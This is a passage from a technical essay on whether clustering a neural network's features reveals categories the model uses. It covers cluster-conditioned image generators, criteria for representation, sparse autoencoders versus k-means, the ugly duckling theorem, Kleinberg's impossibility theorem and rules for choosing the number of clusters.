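4. Search more finely for the largest C that keeps the share above 0.96, and train generators only with fewer clusters than that.

Setting γ = 0.6 is meant to push TEMI to use every cluster, so empty clusters suggest that it can find no further distinctions. On all three datasets, the best number of clusters for generation lay below the bound. However, they chose the 0.96 threshold because it worked on those same three datasets, and they acknowledge that the procedure has the weaknesses of the elbow method, in which one looks for a bend in a plot of a score against the number of clusters.

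The bound also depends on γ. With γ = 1, TEMI used about 36 clusters on CIFAR-10 and 49 on CIFAR-100, almost regardless of how many were available, up to 5,000. Neither number is close to the number of human classes, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. There is also no single best number of clusters for generation, because FID and its DINOv2 version were sometimes best at different numbers on the same data, most clearly on CIFAR-10.

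Very fine partitions can also move generated images away from the training data. Adaloglou and colleagues measured how similar each generated image was to its nearest training image in DINO's feature space, and did the same for real images held out from training. By this measure, the generated images were easiest to tell apart from the real ones at the largest number of clusters they tried. They suspect that some highly specialised clusters conflict with the random noise from which generation starts. If the noise would lead to one rough shape and the cluster index to another, the image may be incoherent. This is compatible with the finding that finer partitions can increase copying, because a model could copy training images for some clusters and produce artefacts for others.

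Some of the clusters look like real categories. When the researchers divided the unlabelled portraits in FFHQ into 400 TEMI clusters, they found groups of people in sunglasses, hats or beanies, groups of small children, and groups of speakers at a microphone. The images shown for each cluster are a random sample, but the researchers picked the clusters to illustrate the point, so we can't tell from these examples how many of the 400 are this clear. The categories in the examples also have ordinary names. The evidence that they are categories comes from looking at the pictures and not from the FID, which was slightly better for k-means (1.99) than for TEMI (2.09) on these portraits.

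### Generators that no longer need clusters

Newer systems often condition on the feature vector itself. The system of Li, Katabi and He, called RCG, first trains a small diffusion model to generate new feature vectors like those of real images. A second model then generates an image to match the vector. They compared this with other signals on ImageNet, using the same image generator each time:

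| Signal | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 14.23 |
| Cluster number | 6.60 |
| Human class | 5.83 |
| Generated feature vector | 5.07 |

The cluster number alone gives about five sixths of the improvement, but the vector works better. Li, Katabi and He argue that clusters can't express differences between images in the same cluster, and that using them assumes the data can be divided into clusters. Their generator can also produce realistic images from points between two vectors, such as a dog in a woollen sweater from a point between a photograph of a Tibetan mastiff and one of wool. For this generator, at least, the space between two categories isn't empty, and a clustering algorithm has to draw its boundary somewhere there.

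Conditioning on feature vectors does not always give better results than conditioning on clusters. When Adaloglou and colleagues conditioned EDM on the feature vectors of real images, the FID for portraits was 1.77, better than with clusters, but the FID for CIFAR-10 was 2.21, worse than with no conditioning.

RCG uses an existing encoder, while SCION, the jointly trained model in *From Pixels, Without Pre-training*, conditions on a feature vector it learns itself. On ImageNet, SCION had an FID of 8.92. With the same basic network and training budget, the FID was 14.27 for RCG, 24.93 when conditioning on human class labels and 55.40 with no conditioning signal.

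The researchers also built SCION up in steps, with shorter training. They first trained the network to produce useful features while it learned to generate images, without feeding those features back in as a conditioning signal. A simple classifier's accuracy on the features rose from 10.65% to 65.43%, while the FID fell only from 61.17 to 57.40. Balancing the two training objectives lowered the FID to 54.79, and conditioning on the feature vector lowered it to 11.66. So human classes can become much easier to recover from a network's activations while its images improve only a little.

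Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoFi-UCGen* that fixed pseudo-labels have no connection to the random noise that determines the rest of the image, which makes the result ambiguous where data are sparse. They also argue that a limited number of clusters can't capture fine distinctions. Their system instead learns five-bit codes, which give 32 coarse groups. Each bit sets whether one block of the noise is centred on a vector μ or on −μ. Code 13, for example, is 01101 in binary, so the three blocks with a 1 are centred on −μ. A further set of continuous numbers controls the details.

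On photographs of 200 bird species, the coarse codes and 32 clusters of DINO features both had an NMI of 0.25 with the species labels, but the FID of the generated images was 12.16 with the codes and 29.07 with the clusters. On photographs of flowers, the codes did better on both measures, with an NMI of 0.51 instead of 0.42 and an FID of 14.63 instead of 26.18. The systems differ in more than their labels, so the codes may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the bird result is another case where image quality changed a great deal and agreement with human categories did not.

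*COT-FM* (2026) still uses discrete clusters. It uses 100 k-means clusters of DINO features to decide which noise to pair with which images during training. This lowered the FID for single-step generation from 2.92 to 2.60.

If continuous signals replace clusters, overseers will lose a useful, countable list of candidate categories. Someone with 400 clusters can look at 20 images from each, or 8,000 in total, in perhaps a few days. The 32 codes of CoFi-UCGen would take an afternoon. RCG's signal is a vector of 256 numbers, with no list of groups to go through. An overseer can still cluster the vectors afterwards, but then has to choose the algorithm and the number of clusters. The generator never received the resulting labels, so its image quality would not be evidence about that partition in particular.

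### A gain without categories

A partition can improve generation even when the data contain no groups. Suppose the data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model can produce only one Gaussian for each cluster index. Without an index, the best Gaussian has mean 0.5 and variance 1/12. Its misfit, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0.18 nats per point. If we cut the data at 0.5 and give each half its own index, the best Gaussians have means of 0.25 and 0.75 and a variance of 1/48, and mixing them reduces the misfit to 0.11 nats. The misfit falls because two narrow humps approximate a flat line better than one wide hump. A cut at 0.3 would also reduce it, though neither 0.3 nor 0.5 is a boundary between two kinds of number.

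Something similar happens with real images. *Guidance Without Labels* (Ducotterd, El Rawas and Unser, 2026) used pretrained generators and fitted a mixture of Gaussians directly to the training images, with no labels and no encoder. To make an image, the method draws one Gaussian from the mixture, starts from noise around its mean, and corrects each generation step so that the result fits that Gaussian's share of the data. This improved the FID on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity portraits for every number of steps tested. On the portraits, 64 steps gave the quality that had previously taken 128.

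All the Gaussians in the mixture have the same round shape, so an image belongs mainly to those whose means are closest to it pixel by pixel. This amounts to a soft version of k-means on raw pixels, and Bao and colleagues had found that such clusters mix objects of many classes. Ducotterd and colleagues also prove that, if every calculation were exact, images from all the Gaussians together would have the same distribution as the real data, which the original generator was already designed to match. The mixture shortens the path from noise to image, so the generator makes smaller errors along the way, but it doesn't add any knowledge of what the images show.

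Better generation is evidence that a partition simplifies the data for a particular generator. The FID can improve whether the partition separates hats from sunglasses or cuts a continuous range at an arbitrary point.

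## When a model can be said to represent a category

Image quality doesn't settle whether a cluster is a category that the model works with. To find out, one has to look at the activations and at what the later layers do with them. Someone who says that a network represents dogs could mean any of three things:

- A simple classifier can tell from the activations whether an image shows a dog. The category is readable.
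- The vectors of dog images form a clump with a gap around it. The category is grouped.
- Later layers rely on the difference between dogs and other things to produce the output. The category is used.

The argument for clustering needs all three. Premise 1 says that the category is readable and used, and premise 2 that it is grouped.

### Readable, grouped and used

The days of the week are a well-studied example from language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the vectors for the seven days form a ring in calendar order, with a clump for each day and little in between. Mistral solved 31 of 49 problems such as "two days from Monday", and moving its activations to another day's place on the ring shifted its answers to match. GPT-2 also groups the days, but it solved only 8 of the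 49 problems and doesn't use the groups for this kind of arithmetic.

A category can also be readable somewhere the model doesn't use it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined a clock time with a day. Later times moved a day's vector round the ring towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The ring therefore holds a faint trace of the time, but pushing the vector halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model reads the time from that direction.

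In the same experiments, the day of the week could be read from the model's vectors even though they weren't grouped by day. On excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day, the vectors for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the seven clouds overlapped. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text. Gupta and colleagues removed this contribution by swapping in the other six days, averaging the seven resulting vectors and subtracting that average. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clean clusters appeared. Running k-means on the raw vectors could easily have grouped them by context instead of by day.

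A model can use a distinction that doesn't divide its inputs into groups. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes each activation by the centre of its region plus an offset from that centre, and tests how well these parts can be used to control particular facts inside Gemma-2-2B. For the continent that something belongs to, the centres alone scored 86%, the same as centres and offsets together. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, removing the offsets lowered the score from 80% to 39%. The model uses that position, but mostly as variation within regions, which a list of clusters wouldn't show.

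If "readable" means that any kind of classifier can recover the category from the activations, then later layers can't use a category that isn't readable, because they can only use what the activations carry. A category also can't form a well-separated group without being readable, because assigning inputs to the nearest centre is itself a way to classify them. Both cases are possible under the usual meaning of "readable", which is that a linear boundary is enough to pick out the category.

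### Criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

The first criterion can be measured with mutual information, the quantity behind NMI. For a property Z and activations h, it can be written as

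I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z | h) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known. To estimate it, one trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts Z from h. On average, a probe's log loss on new inputs can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. Suppose half the inputs have the property, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

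Information is a weak test of representation, however. Processing an image can't add information about what it shows, so the raw pixels carry at least as much as any layer does, and a powerful enough probe could find nearly anything in them. Harding therefore counts only probes that could plausibly stand in for the way the later layers use the activations, so the probe should be linear if those layers are.

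To test the second criterion, one removes the information about Z, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. Removing only that information is hard. A language model that fills the gap in "The man with the children … at us" should prefer "waves" to "wave". If it stops doing so after someone erases the information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, the erasure may also have damaged other information about the sentence's grammar.

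The third criterion separates representing a property from merely varying with it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a small network that has to judge, as one step of its task, whether two faces show the same expression. On some inputs, the part of the network that tracks whether the expressions match treats two different expressions as the same, which may explain why the final answer is wrong.

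Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to two parts of this account. Harding ties each representation to one task, but a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any point to any other, not just how one trip went. Yetman also rejects the third criterion because it links correct representation to success and misrepresentation to failure. A driver who stays on the highways does just as well with a map that is wrong about every other street, and someone who reads a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost. Yetman keeps a version of the use criterion. The map carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but its owner does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent it.

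On Harding's account, the GPT-2 result shows only that the ring doesn't represent days for the arithmetic task. On Yetman's, one would also have to check other behaviour that depends on the day before concluding that the ring doesn't represent days. Overseers usually care about behaviour in general, so Yetman's broader notion is closer to what they need. But representation in this broader sense is harder to rule out, because no list of tasks can show that a model never uses a category.

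The third criterion causes a different problem for clusters. If k-means puts an input in cluster 17, the input belongs to cluster 17 by definition, so the assignment can't be wrong. To say that the model has mistaken a wolf for a dog, someone needs an idea of the category that doesn't come from the clustering. Nobody has such an idea yet for an unnamed category, so an overseer can only apply this test after guessing what the category is.

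### Groups that were there before training

Some clusters would appear even if the network had learned nothing. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a random matrix W with m rows, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/m. For any two inputs x and y, the average of ‖Wx − Wy‖² over all such matrices is exactly ‖x − y‖². Images with similar pixels therefore tend to stay close together, and k-means tends to put them in the same cluster. Real layers are more complicated, but they too tend to keep very similar inputs close together. A cluster of photographs with blue sky at the top may therefore result from their similar pixels and not from anything the network learned in training.

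The usual control is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a network can retain a good deal of information about categories. A classifier trained on features from DeepCluster's untrained network did far better than chance on ImageNet. For language models, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few learned features. Common interpretability scores for those features did not distinguish trained networks from random ones. The paper suggests this may be because random layers preserve structure already in the text, or because they amplify or even create it.

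Neither result measures clusters directly, but the control is easy to adapt. A researcher can cluster the same inputs at the same layer of the trained and untrained networks, with the same k, and compare the two partitions using NMI. A cluster with a close match in the untrained network is no evidence of learning, but it could still be a represented category. For example, even a random network preserves brightness, and a trained network may well use it. A cluster that appears only after training shows that training changed the feature space, but not that the later layers use the change.

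### Predicting clusters from labels

A probe tests one property at a time, so it can overlook a combination of properties. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi turned the procedure around in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*. They ran k-means on the features of ImageNet photographs, then trained a linear model to predict each photograph's cluster from a long list of labels. The labels covered objects, scenes, materials, textures and a few other things, and most came from classifiers trained on other datasets. The score is the mutual information between clusters and labels:

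I(f_K(x); y(x)) = H(f_K(x)) − H(f_K(x) | y(x))

Here f_K(x) is the cluster number of image x, out of K clusters, and y(x) is its list of labels. The first term depends only on the cluster sizes. The linear model's loss on new images is an upper estimate of the second term, so the score is more likely to be too low than too high. The score also rises with K, so comparisons are fair only at the same K.

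The main illustration has four equal clusters at the corners of a square. The bottom two contain red squares on the left and blue squares on the right, and the top two contain blue circles on the left and red circles on the right. A horizontal line separates squares from circles, so a linear probe for shape scores 100%. No straight line separates red from blue, because each colour occupies two opposite corners, and the probe for colour scores 50%, which is chance. The labels "red" and "square" together still pick out exactly one cluster, so knowing both removes all 2 bits of uncertainty about the cluster. The model has grouped the red squares together even though a linear probe can't detect "red".

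On real networks, the score mostly agreed with the accuracy of ordinary linear probes. In one exception, DINO had higher linear accuracy than a later version of SeLa (75.3% against 71.8%), but SeLa's clusters were easier to predict from labels, with an NMI of 70.0 out of 100 against DINO's 68.7. Networks trained with a clustering step generally scored higher than their linear accuracy would suggest, which is not very surprising because their training had pushed the features into clusters.

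The researchers started with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and added labels that ImageNet lacks, one type at a time. For MoCo-v1, an early self-supervised network, scene labels and material labels each raised the NMI by 2.9 points, slightly more than the 2.7 from extra object labels. For its much stronger successor, MoCo-v3, the gains were 0.3 from scenes, 0.2 from materials and 1.5 from extra objects. MoCo-v3's clusters followed the ImageNet classes more closely, although its training did not use them.

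In a third version, MoCo-v2, two clusters matched the class "French horn", and the ImageNet classes couldn't explain the difference between them. Labels for people could, because they separate photographs of someone playing a horn from photographs of a horn alone. Until the researchers added those labels, the network was making a distinction that the label set lacked. The uncertainty that remains about an image's cluster once its labels are known, H(f_K(x) | y(x)), is high wherever the network makes such a distinction. It is just as high where k-means has split a uniform group for no reason, so an overseer can use it to decide where to look for an unnamed category, but not to show that there is one.

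### Regions, directions and curved surfaces

The second premise assumes that a category is a region whose members lie close together and apart from everything else. Continents in Gemma-2-2B fit this description fairly well. A category can also be a direction, such as an image's brightness, where the input has more of the property the further its vector lies along the direction. If there is no gap between the vectors along that direction, where the clusters divide depends on k.

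The third possibility is a curved surface, of which a ring is the simplest case. Engels and colleagues gave a definition of when a feature truly needs several dimensions. They call it reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts a and b in one of two ways:

- The parts are independent: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The feature is a mixture of separate cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be an example, if each breed had its own axis.

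A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible. On a continuous ring with x² + y² = 1, knowing x leaves at most two values for y, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the ring doesn't change that.

Researchers disagree about whether the weekday ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the vector towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the ring represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts but found similar ones for phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy". When they moved an activation round the ring at constant speed in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. With sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors mostly moved towards the centre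 of the ring and stayed in line with one of the two days, rather than filling the gap between them.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is seven separate states arranged in a circle. The evidence is fairly strong for weekdays, but weekdays are already discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. The difference matters a good deal for clustering because k-means with k = 7 suits seven separate states, once the effect of context is removed, whereas a continuous ring has no natural boundaries. A smooth curve drawn through seven average vectors can't distinguish the two cases because it looks the same in both.

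A single direction also seems too simple for most concepts in image networks. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in a blog post for the research company Goodfire that most concepts in the vision models they studied take up several dimensions. Trees, for example, vary in size, species and leaf colour. If there are few clusters, trees fall into one group and these differences are hidden. If there are many, trees are spread over several groups, and the cluster numbers don't show that those groups belong together.

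### What a partition must miss

The clusters of a partition never share an input, so two different categories that have an input in common can't both be clusters. For example, a partition can't have clusters for both "dog" and "animal", because one contains the other, or for both "dog" and "outdoors", because they partly overlap. A tree of clusters, such as hierarchical clustering produces, can include "dog" and "animal" at different levels, but it can't include both "dog" and "outdoors".

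The missing category may still be a union of clusters, provided no cluster mixes its members with non-members. To preserve m independent yes-or-no categories in this way, a partition needs a cluster for every combination, or 2^m in all. Twenty categories would need 1,048,576 clusters, and an overseer who looked through them would find combinations such as red squares, but no single cluster for "red".

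A partition also loses how much of a property an input has, because it records only which group the input belongs to. k-means is further limited to convex clusters, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a cluster stays inside the cluster's region. A category that forms a ring around another one can therefore never be a single k-means cluster.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, avoid the first two of these losses by letting one input have many features at once, each with its own strength. An SAE turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f(x), then tries to rebuild x from them:

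f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W's are learned matrices, the b's are learned vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)), where S penalises active features, so most feature strengths end up at zero. Representing twenty independent categories then takes twenty features instead of a million clusters. k-means can be seen as the extreme case in which every input has exactly one active feature, always at the same strength.

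The two methods overlap. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE with deliberately few features to sort sentences by type of reasoning, and describes this as a form of clustering.

### Clusters against sparse autoencoders

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) compared k-means with SAEs in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted k-means with 16,384 clusters, and SAEs with as many features, to DINOv3's vectors for small patches of ImageNet photographs. They then checked how well the results matched the labelled objects in ADE20K, a separate set of scenes. They defined purity as the share of a feature's 16 strongest patches that belong to one class, and counted a class as found if a single feature picked it out with an average precision of at least 0.3.

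| Method | Active features per patch | Purity | Share of classes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| Standard SAE | 379 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 0.808 | 0.405 |

The Matryoshka version trains several nested sets of features, so that the earliest ones stay general. The k-means clusters were about as pure as the SAE features but found far fewer classes. The best cluster for "person" responded to roads. The measure somewhat understates how well k-means does, because it requires one cluster to capture a whole class. With so many clusters, a class may be spread over dozens of small, pure ones and would then count as missed. This is still a disadvantage for an overseer, who would have to notice that those clusters belong together.

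Shafran and colleagues got the opposite result on language models. Their regions with offsets beat SAEs on all eight tests of control over particular facts. The team also judged 96% of the content of their descriptions interpretable, against 29% for SAEs, but used a different procedure for each.

The offsets make this more than a partition, so the centres alone are a fairer comparison for clustering. In Gemma-2-2B, the centres scored 86% on continents, compared with 72% for SAEs, and 39% on the position of the right answer, compared with 65% for SAEs. Clustering seems to do better than SAEs when the category is a region and worse when it isn't, and an overseer looking for unnamed categories won't know in advance which kind to expect.

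*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features, and three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features. On real activations, random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that many features do not reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start, and that those that do carry most of the useful signal. An overseer who finds a strange feature in one SAE should therefore first check whether a second SAE trained from a different random start finds it too.

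Despite these results, SAEs may still be useful for finding unnamed categories. *Position* (2025), a position paper on their use, argues that the disappointing results come mostly from tasks with known concepts, where simpler methods work better, and that SAEs have done better at finding concepts nobody had specified.

The two approaches also work together. To find their rings, Engels and colleagues clustered the features of an SAE instead of the inputs, grouping features that point in similar directions. An input can then belong to several clusters, because features from several clusters can be active at once. They ranked the 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 by how irreducible each one looked, and the clusters for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. They could not tell whether the other high-ranking clusters were meaningless or they had failed to interpret them.

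## Why one feature space allows many different clusterings

Even if a model's feature space contains clear groups, a clustering algorithm may not return the ones the model uses. This weakens the third premise, which says that the algorithm picks out those groups and not others. The same points can usually be divided in several reasonable ways, and which division the algorithm returns depends on choices unrelated to the model.

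### Two attributes, four groups

Suppose a network records whether each photograph shows an animal or a vehicle and whether it was taken during the day or at night. The feature vectors form four equal groups at the points (±3, ±1). The first coordinate is 3 for animals and −3 for vehicles, and the second is 1 for day and −1 for night.

With k = 2, a split by subject puts the centres at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so every point is a squared distance of 1 from its centre. A split by time of day puts the centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the squared distance is then 9. k-means minimises squared distance, so it separates animals from vehicles.

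Stretching the second axis by a factor of four moves the groups to (±3, ±4). Splitting by subject now leaves a squared distance of 16 between each group and its cluster centre, while splitting by time of day leaves 9, so k-means separates day from night. The photographs haven't changed, and the network's output needn't change, because the next layer could divide the second coordinate by four. If a researcher rescales both coordinates to the same variance, which is common practice, the two splits tie and the result depends on the starting centres.

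| Split into two clusters | Squared distance per point, groups at (±3, ±1) | After stretching the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 1 | 16 |
| Day or night | 9 | 9 |
| Attributes agree or differ | 10 | 25 |

The last row is a category that combines the two attributes. They "agree" when both coordinates have the same sign, which happens for animals by day and vehicles by night. These two groups lie at opposite corners of the rectangle, and so do the other two, so the agreeing and disagreeing clusters would both have their centres at (0, 0). This split leaves as much squared distance as a single cluster would, and stretching the axes doesn't help. With k = 4, each combination gets its own cluster, but an overseer would still have to think of joining two of them to get the agreement category. A later layer could easily compute this category and use it.

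With k = 3, k-means splits either the animals or the vehicles into day and night, but not both. The two solutions are equally good, so the one k-means returns depends on its starting point.

### No similarity without weights

Counting everything that two items have in common does not remove this arbitrariness, because any two items share the same number of possible categories. This result is called the ugly duckling theorem. For example, the four kinds of photograph above can be grouped into 2⁴ = 16 sets, each of which is a possible category. Animals by day and animals by night appear together in four of these sets: the pair itself, the pair with either one of the other kinds, and the set of all four. Animals by day and vehicles by night also appear together in four. With n items, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² categories, whatever the items are. The theorem gets its name because, by this count, a duckling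 is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, applies this to a natural measure of resemblance, the proportion of two things' combined properties that they share. For any two items, four of the 16 categories contain both, four contain only the first and four contain only the second. Every pair therefore has a resemblance of 4/12, or one third.

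Blumson shows that counting only some of the categories can still make any two different items equally similar. Dropping the categories that nothing belongs to leaves every resemblance at one third. Keeping only the most specific ones, such as "animal by day" as a single property, makes every resemblance zero, because no two different items share any. Blumson's solution still counts properties, but weights each one by how natural or important it is.

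Someone then has to supply the weights. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) weights each category by the length of the computer programs that generate it, so simple categories count for more. As this preference for short programs weakens, the differences in similarity between pairs disappear and the ugly duckling result returns.

However, program length depends on the programming language. In a language with words for "animal" and "day", the agreement category needs the longer description "animal if and only if day". If the language instead has words for "animal" and "agree", "day" has to be described as "animal if and only if agree". The three categories are logically symmetrical, since any two determine the third. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but for categories this simple, that amount could easily change which category has the shorter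 description.

Watanabe, who discovered the ugly duckling theorem, treated it in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) as the same kind of problem as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. "Grue" sounds contrived, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

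In clustering, distances determine how much weight each attribute gets. In the original rectangle, a difference of subject adds 36 to the squared distance between two photographs, and a difference in time of day adds 4. These distances build in a prior judgement that subject matters more, and every clustering relies on some such judgement. That judgement comes partly from the network's training and partly from the person who chose the layer, the scaling and the algorithm.

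An overseer wants to know the model's judgement, but distance measures how far an attribute moves the vector, not how much the later layers depend on it. The overlapping weekday groups in Llama-3.1-8B are an example.

### Three conditions that no method can meet

Settling on a set of distances still leaves the choice of algorithm. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take the distances between points and return a partition, and proved that none of them satisfies all three of these conditions:

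- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the partition. (Stretching a single axis, as in the example, is a different operation.)
- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- Consistency: the partition stays the same if points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move farther apart.

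Richness implies that the method puts every point in its own cluster for some distances d, and returns a different partition P for some other distances d′. If we multiply d′ by a number large enough that every distance exceeds the corresponding one in d, scale invariance requires the method to still return P. But moving every pair of points in d farther apart can produce the same enlarged distances. Since every pair is in different clusters under d, consistency requires the method to keep each point in its own cluster, so it can't satisfy all three conditions. Banning one-point clusters doesn't remove the conflict, because a longer version of the argument works for any partition and a finer version of it.

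Any two of the conditions are compatible. Single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest pair of points, can satisfy any two of them, depending on when it stops. Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates only richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates only scale-invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data violates only consistency.

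Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reply that the impossibility comes largely from how Kleinberg stated consistency. Suppose six clusters move apart until they form three distant pairs. The six clusters are as good as they were, but three clusters may now describe the data better, and a sensible method should be allowed to switch to three. Ackerman and Ben-David therefore put the conditions on a score for partitions instead of on the method. Moving the points this way must not worsen a partition's own score, but another partition may come to score better.

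The conditions are then compatible. One score that meets them is the average, over all points, of the distance to the nearest centre divided by the distance to the second nearest. Lower values are better. Other scores meet them too, including one designed for clusters that form long chains, so the user still has to choose a score.

In *Clustering Redemption*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) still set conditions on the partition, as Kleinberg did, but let it change whenever the best number of clusters changes. Single linkage then meets all three conditions, while k-means does so only on favourable data. The proof for k-means requires every point to be more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own, and the largest cluster to be at most one and a half times the size of the smallest. The categories in a model's training data will rarely be so well separated or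 so equal in size.

### The same images, four taxonomies

These arguments leave open whether the choice matters much with real encoders. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman tested this in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* with Clevr-4, a set of about 8,400 computer-generated images. Each image shows between one and ten objects that all have the same shape, texture and colour. The images can be grouped by shape, texture, colour or count, which gives four equally valid taxonomies of ten categories each. The researchers drew the four attributes independently, so a clustering that matches one taxonomy perfectly must score near chance on the other three.

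They ran k-means on the features of ten pretrained encoders and matched the clusters to the ten categories of each taxonomy in whatever way gave the highest accuracy. Random clusters would score a little over 10%. Five of the encoders show the pattern:

| Encoder | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 11.6% | 98.1% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| DINO | 16.0% | 86.2% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
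| CLIP | 12.4% | 78.7% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| SwAV | 13.1% | 65.5% | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| MAE | 15.1% | 13.5% | 64.7% | 13.9% |

Nine of the ten encoders favoured shape, and MAE favoured colour. None produced clusters that followed texture or count, although a small network trained with full labels learned all four taxonomies almost perfectly. Someone who clustered DINOv2's features would find ten neat groups of shapes and might conclude that the encoder ignores colour.

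MAE's features show why that conclusion wouldn't follow. Vaze and colleagues computed the features' principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, removed the top three and ran k-means again. Accuracy on shape rose almost sevenfold. The features already contained the information about shape, but larger variation along other directions had dominated the clustering. Removing the dominant directions did in a real network what stretching the weaker ones did in the two-attribute example.

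Training choices at least partly determine what an encoder favours. In another experiment, Vaze and colleagues trained networks to group the images by colour, with labels for half of the colours. Adding random colour changes during training lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 26.1%. When the networks grouped images by the number of objects, blanking out patches of the images during training lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 46.6%, presumably because the patches could hide objects.

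Labels for some categories can indicate which taxonomy the user wants, but a fixed bias toward one taxonomy can persist despite them. With labels for five of the ten counts, a small network trained from scratch reached 67.6%, while one that started from DINOv2 reached 51.3%. An overseer looking for an unnamed category lacks even these partial labels.

Clevr-4 exaggerates the problem in one respect, because attributes in real photographs tend to be correlated. Most bananas are yellow, for example, and most fire engines are red. One clustering can therefore agree fairly well with several taxonomies, which makes the result less arbitrary but harder to interpret. If a cluster contains yellow, curved objects, it is unclear whether they were grouped by colour or by shape.

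### Choosing the number of clusters

Changing k, the number of clusters, can change which attributes the clusters show, so overseers need some way to choose it. They can't rely on the k that gives the best generated images, because it varies with the generator. They also can't choose k by minimizing the residual sum of squares, because the best achievable value keeps falling as k grows.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues turn the elbow method into an exact rule by choosing the number of clusters, k, that maximises OPT(k − 1)/OPT(k), where OPT(k) is the lowest sum of squared distances achievable with k clusters.

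The silhouette is a score for each point, averaged over the data:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the point sits firmly in its cluster, and a negative value suggests that it belongs in another one.

Both can miss groups that are easy to see. If the points in each of the four groups at (±3, ±1) have an average squared distance of 0.2 from their group's centre, the standard deviation in each direction is about 0.3. Neighbouring centres are at least 2 apart, so a plot would show four separate clumps.

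| k | Squared distance per point | OPT(k − 1)/OPT(k) | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.72 |

Both criteria rank two clusters above four, so an overseer who trusted them would miss the difference between day and night. If the groups were much tighter, both would rank four above two. The number of clusters chosen depends on the relative sizes of the gaps, even when every gap is wide.

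Neither criterion can show that the data has no groups. The elbow rule excludes k = 1, and the silhouette is undefined there because it needs a second cluster. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best partition into k clusters cuts the range into equal pieces, and OPT(k) is proportional to 1/k². The ratio OPT(k − 1)/OPT(k) is 4 for k = 2 and 2.25 for k = 3, and it keeps falling as k grows, so the elbow rule selects k = 2 even though the data has no groups.

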